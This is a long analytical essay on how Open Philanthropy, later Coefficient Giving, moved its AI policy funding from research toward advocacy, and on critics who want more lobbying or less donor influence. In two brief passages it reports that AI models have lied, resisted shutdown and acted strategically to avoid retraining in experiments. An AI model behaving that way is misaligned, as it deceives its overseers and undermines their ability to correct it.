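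Muehlhauser admitted that he had hired too late for AI governance work of every kind, not that Open Philanthropy should have funded advocacy sooner, though critics might read it that way. A larger team in 2021 might have made more research grants. Still, his uncertainty about goals had delayed the hiring, which left a small team with little time to learn about advocacy groups. His early doubts therefore probably held advocacy back both directly and through the hiring delay.

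Another participant asked whether the team would hire someone who opposed policies that its grantees promoted, such as strong restrictions on open-source AI. Muehlhauser said it would, because the grantees disagreed among themselves and he "really did mean the 'tentative'" in the title of his list. He added that someone who thoroughly rejected the team's approach and had no persuasive alternative for reducing existential risk might not fit in.

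### Which advocates to back

Open Philanthropy soon faced public criticism for being too timid. On 15 December 2023, one of its staff posted a summary of the European Union's new AI law, *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* (tlevin, 2023). A reader, Akash, replied that it left out the political fight over whether the law should cover general-purpose models, including the open letters, opinion articles and private appeals. Akash also thought people were right to criticise Open Philanthropy as "too wary of advocacy, campaigns, lobbying", and suspected that its money and influence had led the field to put too much into research.

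The author was Trevor Levin. Akash addressed him as Trevor, and tlevin's forum profile lists his job as programme associate in AI governance at Open Philanthropy. Two months earlier, Muehlhauser had named Trevor Levin as one of his three recent recruits. According to his profile, Levin posts in a personal capacity unless he says otherwise.

Levin answered that Open Philanthropy's strategy was "pretty bullish on supporting comms and advocacy work", but that its staff had needed time to learn about the opportunities and begin funding them. He thought it "far from clear" that people should have moved from policy research, or from work on the ground in Brussels, to public campaigning. Levin was an employee describing his employer's strategy in a forum thread, so his account is decent evidence of what the team thought but weaker than a published policy.

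Akash then asked for names. Before giving any, Levin added what he called an "extra-heavy" personal disclaimer, which also appears in the LessWrong copy of the thread. He agreed that Open Philanthropy had published less of its thinking on advocacy than would be ideal. He wrote that the environment was becoming more adversarial and that being too open could undermine the groups Open Philanthropy worked with.

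Levin named the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, as advocates who were already funded. He said both understood the technical problems that policy had to solve and had a strong record of getting ideas across to the people who mattered, though he did not know in detail how their work was going. He also praised several groups that were more outspoken, but said he could be enthusiastic about a project without thinking Open Philanthropy should fund it.

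He mainly advised advocates to do whatever they could do well. Someone who had spent years around Congress might meet its staff, a gifted writer might start a blog, and a veteran of animal welfare campaigns might try the same methods on AI. He wanted them to avoid misleading implications as well as false statements, and to be plain about how strong their evidence was. He worried a great deal about winning quickly with bad arguments. He also hoped to keep the issue somewhat bipartisan and to avoid further alienating researchers who work on bias in AI or on machine learning in general, though he accepted that advocates would sometimes have to make enemies.

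In another personal comment, tlevin applied the point to how much advocates ask for. Many people in AI safety hoped to shift the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians take seriously, by asking for something radical. Levin thought this could make an advocate's allies and more moderate ideas look unreasonable too, especially to busy officials who judge a proposal by who supports it. He thought the more effective people in Washington looked for small wins that were good in themselves and left less to ask for next time. He knew of little systematic evidence on either side and asked readers for some.

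Levin's comments help explain how a funder could start paying for advocacy while still unsure which laws would do good. In Muehlhauser's 2020 calculation, the possibility of harm made a grant much less attractive, and his examples of harm came from the policy itself. Levin was concerned about harm from the messenger and the message, which a funder can reduce by choosing its grantees carefully, without waiting for a theory of which goals are good. Neither man put it this way, but it fits what both wrote.

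But such a test favours people whom officials in Washington already trust. A new group that wants to rouse the public has no record to show, and it may have to say things that make officials uncomfortable. If officials are ignoring a danger because no voter mentions it, they may listen politely to a group with good access and still not act.

Muehlhauser acknowledged the strength of this argument. In a later personal note, published in *lukeprog's quick takes*, he also called "the lack of political will" the greatest barrier to action that would reduce the risk. He wanted people who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone to say so "loudly and repeatedly". But he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of sight. His examples included export controls on chips, AI companies' safety policies and the draft code of practice under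 the EU's AI law. He wrote that public argument might be necessary but was far from sufficient. His examples show that quiet work can succeed, but not how much more it would have achieved with more public pressure.

Funding limits also complicated Levin's hope for support from both parties. In November 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The boundaries were fuzzy, and Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors. He maintained that the real shortage was of good proposals rather than money, and that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available to fund them.

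### Smaller requests in 2025

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy again advertised for someone to lead its "US AI policy engagement and advocacy work". According to *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor*, the recruit would again direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year, now on a team that hoped to distribute over $150 million a year. Open Philanthropy described staff capacity as its "primary constraint". Starting pay had risen from about $144,000 in 2023 to between $187,000 and $228,000, and Open Philanthropy now generally wanted at least five years of relevant experience. The recruit could report to Levin, who had given his personal opinions in 2023 and by then led the US policy work.

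The description no longer included lobbyists or media campaigns. Open Philanthropy wrote instead that it did not expect the employee to have to register as a lobbyist. That statement concerned the employee's own conversations with officials and did not address what grantees might do.

The policy goals had also become more modest. The notice listed four that the work "might initially focus on". A further notice in October 2025, now published as Coefficient Giving's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, revised them.

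| Notice | Policy goals | Money per new post, first year | Team's yearly aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Options such as Muehlhauser's 12 ideas | $10–30 million | Over $100 million |
| Early 2025 | Transparency about what frontier systems can do and how safe they are; security standards and testing requirements; government capacity to monitor and respond; international frameworks | $10–30 million | Over $150 million |
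| October 2025 | Transparency about what frontier systems can do; security standards; evaluation for national security risks; institutional capacity to deal with security risks | $10–30 million, for those who focus on grants | Hundreds of millions |

Licences for developers, the core of the 2023 list, appear in neither of the later sets. Chip tracking, liability and emergency shutdown are also missing from both. Testing requirements remained in early 2025 and then became evaluations for national security risks. Muehlhauser left international frameworks off his 2023 list because he had seen no feasible proposal. Open Philanthropy included them in early 2025 but had dropped them by October. The October notice also asked for "a commitment to advancing bipartisan approaches".

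The money per post stayed the same while the team's total giving grew. Using the lowest figure for each total, $30 million would have been 30 per cent of the team's giving in 2023 and 20 per cent in early 2025. This doesn't establish that advocacy's share was falling, because Open Philanthropy was looking for one or two people in October, how much grantmaking they did would depend on their experience and interests, and other staff could also fund advocacy.

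Open Philanthropy did not explain why the goals changed, but its chief executive described the political climate in a March 2025 letter, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). He called policy progress in 2024 "disappointing". California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a series of much-discussed Senate forums on AI had led to no meaningful legislation, and a well-organised lobby against safety regulation had emerged. Berger had not predicted such a strong reaction. He found it hard to say how much of it was inevitable given the money at stake, but wondered about "avoidable oversteps from safety advocates". In a footnote, he added that the original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised at least some thoughtful and influential opponents.

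If Berger was right about those opponents, advocates had done some of the damage that Levin feared. This suggests that Open Philanthropy then chose goals that would provoke fewer people and that a Republican administration could accept. National security, which is prominent in the October notice, is a natural way to appeal to such an administration. The documents don't establish that this was the reason, however. The staff may instead have come to think transparency was more useful than licensing, or may simply have described the job in terms that would attract applicants from both parties.

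Berger was expanding Open Philanthropy's policy work despite a bad year. He announced that a director of government relations and two communications officers would probably start within about a month, partly to help grantees communicate better. But in this letter he was more enthusiastic about technical safety research, where he saw better returns. He thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to fund it and planned to spend at least $40 million on it over the next few months.

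### The leaders' explanation

Later in 2025, Berger and Emily Oehlsen, the two most senior members of staff, published *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an account of how Open Philanthropy's thinking had developed. They quoted Muehlhauser's doubts from 2020 about whether regulation would help or harm, and explained that the organisation had concentrated on research, new institutions and training because of this uncertainty. Oehlsen was by then president and oversaw the AI work.

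They described four changes since those early days. AI had improved very quickly, and several companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence. The heads of leading AI companies had agreed that preventing a catastrophe should be a global priority. Researchers had begun to see the predicted problems in real systems, some of which behaved strategically to avoid retraining. Governments, particularly in the United States and China, had started to treat AI as a contest.

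These are reasons to take AI risk more seriously and to expect more openings for policy, but they don't show that any particular law would help. Berger and Oehlsen acknowledged "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about the effects of different policies. In 2020 this kind of doubt had been an argument for learning more before acting, but five years later the leaders expected to learn partly by acting. They said Open Philanthropy would take "an iterative approach", trying different ways of making a difference and adapting as it learned.

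This is a stronger argument for advocacy than anything in the 2023 documents, if the mistakes are reversible. A failed briefing does little harm, and the people who gave it learn what officials object to. A campaign that makes a permanent enemy, or turns safety into one party's cause, is much harder to undo. Berger and Oehlsen seem to have had the partisan danger in mind, since they made bipartisan support a guiding principle and called it a mistake to frame safety in simple partisan terms.

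They also wanted regulation to be proportionate to the risk. They were often sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms and considered it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. The staff behind the CSET grant had criticised the pursuit of technological superiority. The two positions are compatible, since a country can stay ahead and still be careful, but the leaders had moved closer to the way Washington talks about AI.

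The policy work that Open Philanthropy's leaders said they valued included proposals to make large developers adopt safety and security practices. They named two bills, the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in Congress and California's SB 53. They had not publicly endorsed binding legislation in the earlier years, when the organisation put research first. They introduced the list as work "some but not all of which we have funded", so it does not establish that they had paid anyone to campaign for either bill.

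### Caleb Watney and the institutions that don't exist yet

The organisation continued to hire people to influence policy after it changed its name. Zachary Atran, a senior policy adviser (Coefficient Giving, *Zachary Atran*), joined in March 2026 from the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, where he had worked on a bipartisan task force on AI. The organisation also advertised for a programme officer to fund communications (Coefficient Giving, *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*), a specialist post for the media work that the 2023 notice had mentioned briefly.

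On 9 July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney had become its first managing director of public policy. He would oversee US AI policy, government relations and the Abundance and Growth Fund, which supports economic and scientific progress, according to *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser had helped to recruit Watney and would eventually hand him the US portfolio. Muehlhauser's own team became AI Governance and International Policy.

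Watney had been co-founder and joint chief executive of the Institute for Progress, one of the two recipients Levin had named as examples of funded advocacy. In his statement he called for "wise, capable institutions", many of which did not exist yet. He wrote that philanthropy should help create them, so that there would be "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people on hand "to debate the tradeoffs".

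On its own, this sounds more like Open Philanthropy's view in 2020 than its view in 2023. Ideas on a shelf come from policy research and development, and CSET's founders could have described reports and trained officials the same way. The *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* notice for Watney's new team does not contain the word "advocacy", which all three earlier notices used. It also names no policy goals, whereas the earlier notices pointed to 12 and then to four.

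Yet much of the work described in that notice is advocacy in the ordinary sense. Coefficient Giving wanted people who understood how coalitions form and could build support for AI governance "that survives changes in power". If such a coalition agrees on a law, someone will have to advocate for it. Coefficient Giving also wanted "policy entrepreneurship", meaning identifying organisations and ideas that ought to exist and finding founders for them. Each new grantmaker would allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, sometimes substantially more, compared with the $10 million to $30 million expected in the earlier notices.

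Watney's appointment therefore seems to continue the turn towards advocacy while narrowing the kind the funder prefers. Think tanks and coalitions that can work with both parties fit his description well, as they did Levin's. A group that exists to rally the public behind one demand fits it badly, because he wants debate about tradeoffs that most campaigns want settled. This is an inference from a short statement and a recruitment notice, which were written to welcome a new colleague or attract others and do not rule out grants to campaign groups.

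The same notice gives one clue to how far the new team might go. In its list of achievements, Coefficient Giving says its housing grantees "led the charge" for two specific measures that governments adopted, New York's City of Yes zoning reform and California's SB 79. The notice doesn't name any AI measure that Coefficient Giving wants anyone to fight for.

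## The view that most of the money should go to advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe thinks the funders of AI policy work changed far too little. In 2025, posting as Mass_Driver, he published a seven-part sequence called *An Activist View of AI Governance*, in which he urged them to pay for many more people to persuade politicians and fewer to write papers. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington lobbying group that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund, and his first post was partly an appeal for money to keep it open, so he had a stake in the answer. But he told readers that they could reject his group and still accept the general argument, and most of it does not depend on CAIP.

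### Why ideas need advocates

Green-Lowe argues that a developer that releases a risky model keeps most of the profit and glory, while everybody shares the damage if something goes badly wrong. He thinks carmakers once left out seat belts for much the same reason. He expects technical safety research to spread more easily, because engineers already want models that follow instructions and the industry will adopt a cheap way of making them do so without being pushed. He doesn't expect companies to accept outside audits on their own, since they expect to lose by them. His complaint is therefore only about governance research. When one reader objected that alignment research looked like a better bet than out-lobbying a very rich industry, Green-Lowe replied that he had nothing against technical research, and the reader ended up agreeing with him.

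Green-Lowe thinks governments have to change those incentives, and that Congress is the best place to start because it is strong enough to overrule the companies and seldom repeals what it passes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, by contrast, did not outlast his presidency. Open Philanthropy's leaders accept part of this. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen spoke well of proposals to make large developers adopt safety practices, though one of the two bills they named was a California one. Congress enacted none of Muehlhauser's examples of concrete progress, which were chip export controls, company safety policies and a European code of practice. Green-Lowe could fairly answer that a president can lift export controls and a company can drop its policy, but the examples are still a reason to doubt that everything depends on Congress.

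Ideas also need help to reach Congress. Green-Lowe imagines a congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six subjects, which leaves 500 hours for technology. If technology has 20 topics, including AI, and AI has 25 competing proposals, each AI proposal gets one hour a year. Interruptions cut that to 20 or 30 minutes. Meanwhile, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. The numbers of topics and proposals are guesses, but Green-Lowe saw signs of the same problem in his meetings. In December 2024, at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a congressman's district office asked him for something explaining what a data centre is.

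Muehlhauser has said much the same, calling the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, but he and Green-Lowe disagree about what a funder should do about it.

### Three researchers for every advocate

In May 2025 Green-Lowe tried to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He used the websites of organisations he knew, with some help from LinkedIn, to sort their staff mainly by job title. He counted people with titles such as researcher, fellow or policy analyst as researchers, counted communications directors and government relations staff as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two. He left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers, and groups that mainly recruit people or raise money. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers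 for every advocate. Allowing for mistakes, he was confident that the true ratio was between three and four.

He kept the list private because some groups prefer not to be known for AI safety, but he offered to show it to people with particular concerns. Readers who haven't seen the list can't check its entries, though they can still check his assumptions.

| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
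|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Include CAIP's ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Include the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies AI trends | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Include 64 research posts at three British institutes | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, at half a professional's effectiveness | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
| A quarter of researchers' work is really advocacy, as good as a professional's | 151.9 | 106.4 | 1.4 |

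Green-Lowe rightly said that even if researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, research still outweighs advocacy by almost three to one. A larger doubt is that a count by job title may miss advocacy done by researchers. The Institute for Progress, which Levin named as an example of funded advocacy, is a think tank, and its policy analysts would probably be counted as researchers. Ash Carter, who stayed behind after a briefing to draft the Nunn-Lugar bill, would have been counted as one too. For advocacy to equal research, about 36 per cent of the researchers' work would have to be advocacy of professional quality.

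Green-Lowe suspects that at least some researchers overestimate how much of their time has a real effect on policy. He suggests that researchers ask themselves which officials they have talked to this month, and what those officials will now do differently. Nobody has systematically asked the 200 people on his list these questions. Until somebody does, the ratio of research to advocacy could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to nearly 5, which means more research than advocacy even at the low end.

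The ratio also counts people rather than money, and it covers the whole field, not just Open Philanthropy's grantees. One of Green-Lowe's former colleagues at CAIP thought five to one was more realistic. The colleague also guessed that 2.5 per cent of all AI safety money went to direct advocacy, the kind that 501(c)(4) groups do, with a range of 1 to 15 per cent. Both estimates predate the rise of the campaign committees that had become major spenders on the safety side by autumn 2026.

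### How much research is enough

Green-Lowe objects to the ratio by comparing advocates to builders and researchers to surveyors. He argues that if 1,000 workers are building houses, it makes sense for one of them to survey the land full-time, because the survey makes all the others more productive, but if there are only two workers, both should be hammering.

He then ranks policy work by its distance from a decision. Passing a law is level 0, persuading politicians is level 1, and drafting the text is level 2. Commenting on a proposal or suggesting a new one is level 3, and general theory is level 4. His examples of level 4 include a 73-page RAND report on whether AI could cause human extinction, which mostly recommends more research. He thinks 10 or 20 per cent of the field should draft text and most of the rest should persuade politicians.

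He also writes the value of governance work as *Q* × *P*, where *Q* is the quality of the ideas and *P* is the power of the advocates. If *P* is close to zero, better ideas achieve almost nothing. If *Q* rises in proportion to the number of researchers and *P* in proportion to the number of advocates, the product is largest when the two groups are equal, so the formula doesn't by itself favour a majority of advocates. On Green-Lowe's figures, each group would then have about 129 people, and the product would be 48 per cent higher than it is now.

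Advocates should outnumber researchers only if there is already a stock of good ideas to use. If the existing usable research equals one year's output from all 202.5 researchers, the best division for the coming year is about 230 advocates and 28 researchers. If there is almost no usable research, the best division is again half and half. The case for giving most of the money to advocacy therefore depends almost entirely on his claim that enough research exists.

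#### Green-Lowe's answer to sign uncertainty

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser found little agreement about which goals would do good, and in 2023 he still called his policy ideas tentative. Green-Lowe replied that a tentative stance was no longer appropriate by 2025. He argued that researchers had explained why AI systems might seek power, and that models had lied and resisted shutdown in experiments, at least occasionally. He wrote that nobody needed to know whether superintelligence would arrive in 2027 or 2047 to see that some regulation was needed.

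He supported this with a rough calculation, estimating that a strict scheme like CAIP's would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. By his reckoning, a law with a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion, even if each life were valued at only $1 million.

The calculation leaves out Muehlhauser's worry that the law could do harm. If the law had a 0.05 per cent chance of causing a billion deaths, for instance by handing the lead to a less careful country, its expected value would fall to $500 billion. At 0.1 per cent, it would be zero. In each case the costs of compliance hardly matter, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the law is more likely to help or to harm.

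Green-Lowe considers the possible harms. He thinks companies won't leave the United States, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called threats to leave "just theater". He doubts that rules would drive out small competitors, because a firm that can spend $1 billion on computing can afford $1 million for an audit. He also thinks modest rules are very unlikely to lead to nationalisation, and points out that the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952.

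These answers are convincing for audits and whistleblower protection, but less so for CAIP's own model bill, which would let a new federal office block the release of an AI system. One reader pointed out that investment could move abroad even if the companies stayed, and that American cloud firms might end up offering Chinese models. Green-Lowe answered that a small loss of American influence was worth accepting for a lower risk of catastrophe. That is reasonable, but he thereby concedes that whether the bill would help on balance depends on how large each effect is.

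People who want more advocacy also disagree about what to advocate. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), by an individual donor, favoured policy work because alignment research might well not succeed in time, and was most optimistic about campaigns to pause or slow AI development. Green-Lowe reported that talking to congressional aides about a pause tended to produce blank stares and end the meeting quickly. Muehlhauser had deliberately left out laws that would only slow AI down. People with these views could agree to spend more on advocacy and still fund campaigns with conflicting aims.

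Open Philanthropy did not accept that the research was finished. In 2025, its leaders described a larger role for policy work but were still unsure what effects different policies would have.

#### The orphaned policies

To show that many policy ideas are already available, Green-Lowe listed 11 "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody had worked out in detail or taken to decision-makers. In 2020, for example, GovAI suggested that AI companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits with the rest of humanity, and its paper included a set of tax brackets. Five years later, as far as he knew, nobody had written the clause that a company would put in its charter. He also knew of nobody who had drafted a letter that the Justice Department could use to assure AI companies that it would not prosecute them for agreeing on safety standards.

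Other items on the list are much less ready. Green-Lowe wants AI developers to carry insurance, but CAIP never settled how much coverage to require or which harms to cover. He also wants the government to monitor large collections of advanced chips, but he found no concrete estimates of what the necessary hardware would cost or how long it would take to make, so he asks researchers to find out. A senator considering either idea would soon ask an advocate questions that nobody could answer.

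The list is therefore good evidence of a shortage of policy development, and it strongly supports his complaint about abstract research. It gives less support to the idea that most current researchers should be lobbying instead, because several of these policies need a few months of dull, specific research before anyone can lobby for them.

#### How much time is left

Green-Lowe estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might produce working rules by October 2027. Since no such support existed, and building it might take three years, he thought 2030 was more likely. The forecasters he cited expected superintelligence in 2027 or 2028. If they are right, even the immediate shift he wanted would come too late for Congress to act, whereas if the crucial period comes decades later, there is time to do more research first. His case is most persuasive for the years in between,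 and he did expect superintelligence by the mid-2030s even if shortages of data or electricity slowed progress. A short deadline is still worse for abstract research than for advocacy, because the research needs advocates afterwards.

### Who reads the applications

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argues that funders kept paying for research rather than advocacy because of their own backgrounds. He looked up the staff who seemed to work on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. He counted people as political experts only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years, not including think tanks, and had held at least one job there that involved persuading others to take a political position.

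He found one clear political expert, five close calls, ten people with about a year's experience and 15 people from research backgrounds. He counted each close call as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 per cent of one, for a total of five experts. He also counted the five close calls and three of the ten as half a researcher each, which brought the number of researchers to 19. That makes 3.8 researchers for every expert, close to his ratio for the whole field.

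The match is weaker than it looks. The ratio drops to 2.2 to one if each close call counts as a full expert instead of a researcher, and it is 15 to one if only the clear cases count. Some of the close calls were vacancies at Longview, and the researchers include recent graduates. The published totals also combine the five funders, so the ratio for Open Philanthropy alone can't be calculated from them.

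Even an accurate census could not show that the staff determined the strategy. The strategy may instead explain the staff, since a funder that believes in research will hire researchers. Muehlhauser hired so few people before 2022 because he doubted his strategy. Open Philanthropy was also looking for political experience before 2025, and in 2023 it invited people with Washington experience to apply for its advocacy post. Green-Lowe did credit it with hiring a real political expert in April 2025, but he has a good case that this was late, because AI regulation had by then been in the headlines for two years.

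Coefficient Giving's staff have since described a shortage of all kinds of grantmakers. In May 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. A reader recalled being told that the job needed fairly senior people focused on AI safety. Julian Hazell, who works on the grants, clarified that seniority was not essential, and that several recruits had come straight from university and been useful quite soon. An organisation this short of staff might neglect advocacy without any bias against it. But recruits straight from university lack the years of experience on Capitol Hill that Green-Lowe complained were missing.

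His other explanation is that funders judge applications too informally. In an earlier job, he had helped about 30 counties distribute money for homelessness services using published scoring sheets. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He wanted AI funders to use a similar system but be free to overrule the score if they explained why.

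One grantmaker replied that advocates scored on meetings would arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of the meetings as well. Another grantmaker had once hoped to estimate how much each grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think this too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on judgement. Green-Lowe had also written that the results of governance work were close to impossible to measure. When a reader challenged this, he admitted that he had spoken "too loosely" and proposed measures that convinced the reader, including edits to bills and endorsements quoted in a congressional office's press releases.

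Such scores might not favour advocacy. Green-Lowe's former colleague thought funders were already too fond of immediate, concrete outputs, which puts an advocacy group at a disadvantage if it spends years building relationships for one important vote.

### What could go wrong

Green-Lowe likes Congress because its laws last, but that permanence would also make a bad AI law dangerous. According to his former colleague, Congress has on average fully repealed less than one law per two-year term. Both answer that legislators can make a bill's mistakes easier to correct by including an expiry date or an office that keeps its technical thresholds up to date. Such provisions would help if technology overtook the law, but less so if powerful companies came to benefit from a bad rule and lobbied to keep it.

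A second danger is that AI safety becomes one party's cause. A LessWrong reader argued that this had partly happened. In the reader's account, advocates took technocratic ideas to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them, and that alone turned many previously fairly neutral Republicans against the subject. Green-Lowe largely agreed, but he thought the Republican opposition was weak and blamed the decision to seek an executive order without bipartisan support. He advised groups to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, and thought about four hours of training would teach most advocates to avoid partisan language. The reader replied that people who think time is short will naturally turn to the president when Congress looks stuck. This is a difficulty for Green-Lowe, who thinks time is very short but also wants advocates to accept a refusal from Congress.

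The funder shares his preference for bipartisan work, but its main donor, Good Ventures, once limited how far it could act on that preference. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that Good Ventures was reluctant to fund some right-of-centre advocacy, but that the boundaries might shift. Good Ventures later became willing to consider a wider range of such work, case by case.

A failed campaign may also make the next one harder. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that if even California rejects a modest safety bill, politicians elsewhere may conclude that the case for safety is weak. Green-Lowe thinks the opposition is always there and only becomes visible when somebody introduces a serious bill. With 299 lobbyists watching, he can't imagine one going unnoticed. His argument is persuasive about the companies, but it doesn't account for the thoughtful critics who, in Berger's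 opinion, objected to the original version of SB 1047. They may have been reacting to the draft's contents, in which case a better draft would have met less opposition.

Some grantmakers worry that advocacy groups compete for the same people's time. If an aide has only half an hour a year for an AI proposal, a second group asking for a meeting may only take time from the first. Then *P* would not keep growing in proportion to the number of advocates, and it would make less sense to add another 100 of them. Green-Lowe's former colleague thought the competition was mainly between different causes, and that one good event makes people want more. Representative Bill Foster, for example, came to a CAIP demonstration of AI risks and later attended other events on AI safety, though one congressman is weak evidence. Groups also seem more likely to compete when they bring different bills to the same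 office than when they all support one.

Weak advocates might do harm as well as waste time. Green-Lowe thinks anyone who stays calm, listens and is reasonably polite will avoid doing harm, since politicians deal with difficult people all day. Levin worried that even a perfectly polite person can make an extreme demand that discredits more moderate allies. One potential donor wrote that people outside Washington can't easily tell whether a group is offending officials or crowding out better groups. These risks give a funder good reason to choose advocacy groups carefully, but not to prefer research over a group with a good reputation.

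Readers of the LessWrong post *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* argued about whether people used to open debate could do politics at all. One feared that planning a political strategy in public would mean publishing the "source code" of a deception. Another answered that effective politics doesn't need deception, and that too few people had tried being completely honest with politicians. Green-Lowe also favored honesty. He thought groups gained little by presenting themselves as ordinary think tanks, since officials who believed them would have no special reason to call them in an AI emergency.

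The most practical disagreement is about whether there are enough good advocates to fund. Muehlhauser said in 2024 that the shortage was of good proposals, not money. Green-Lowe thinks money can create a supply of good advocates. He would double or triple the budgets of the existing advocacy groups, and pay recruiters about 20 per cent of each new employee's salary to find people with the right contacts. He would also promise funding for several years, because an experienced lobbyist with a family and a mortgage won't leave a secure job for a six-month grant.

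His former colleague counted more than ten fellowships that train people for AI safety research and none that lead directly into advocacy. The colleague also reported that Open Philanthropy seemed open to proposals for an organisation to fill this gap. Open Philanthropy's own technology policy fellowship doesn't fill it, because the Horizon Institute, which took over the fellowship, stays neutral on policy.

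## The view that the money already has too much influence

People who want more advocates have little use for the Horizon Institute because it is neutral. Other critics see its fellowship as proof that Open Philanthropy already had too much power over AI policy. Some object that wealthy donors can shape laws without answering to voters. Others say the money manufactured the public's distrust of AI, or that it serves the donors' financial interest in Anthropic.

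### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, soon after Open Philanthropy advertised its first advocacy post, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The reporter, Brendan Bordelon, found that Horizon was paying fellows who worked on AI or biosecurity in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI companies. Others worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and two congressional committees important to AI law.

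The objection to this arrangement is that a donor who pays for enough congressional staff with AI expertise can influence which dangers legislators hear about first, and voters cannot remove the donor. This doesn't require a conspiracy, because so few staff in Congress understand AI that one who does can have a large say in what a senator worries about. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a supposedly independent foundation.

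Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then move on. If he was right, a hearing on human extinction would take time that legislators might have spent on biased or intrusive systems already in use. Green-Lowe also assumes that legislators have limited attention when he asks for more advocates.

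Bordelon documented who paid the fellows and where they worked, but he did not show that any fellow had changed a bill or persuaded an office to care more about extinction. Young's spokesperson said the office's fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was busy with biotechnology. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip factories and research. Heinrich's office and the House Science Committee said their fellows did work on AI, under the direction of permanent staff. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply. These offices had reason to play down a fellow's importance, but two of the six placements seem to have had little to do with AI law.

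Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, choose people for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that his organisation had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were running the programme as Open Philanthropy consultants. Federal law allows outside groups to pay for fellows in Congress, and both pointed out that others, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also do so.

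The replies leave some doubt. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It added that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the document doesn't prove that anyone screened candidates for their beliefs. But Open Philanthropy had announced the fellowship in 2021 as a way to build a community around its own longtermist interests, which suggests that the programme was not wholly indifferent to what fellows thought. Levine also declined to say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's income still came from it, though a legislator deciding whether to accept a fellow would want both figures.

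It is less fair to call the arrangement secret, because Bordelon took many of the placements from Horizon's website and the description of fellows drafting legislation from an Open Philanthropy website. Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that its fellows were directly influencing policy. Bordelon had quoted critics who thought the influence was hidden, but Lazzaro presented that view as a finding.

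### A private licensing proposal

Bordelon had stronger evidence about RAND, a large think tank that advises the US government. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations funded by the founder of eBay. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the plan and his name off the public internet.

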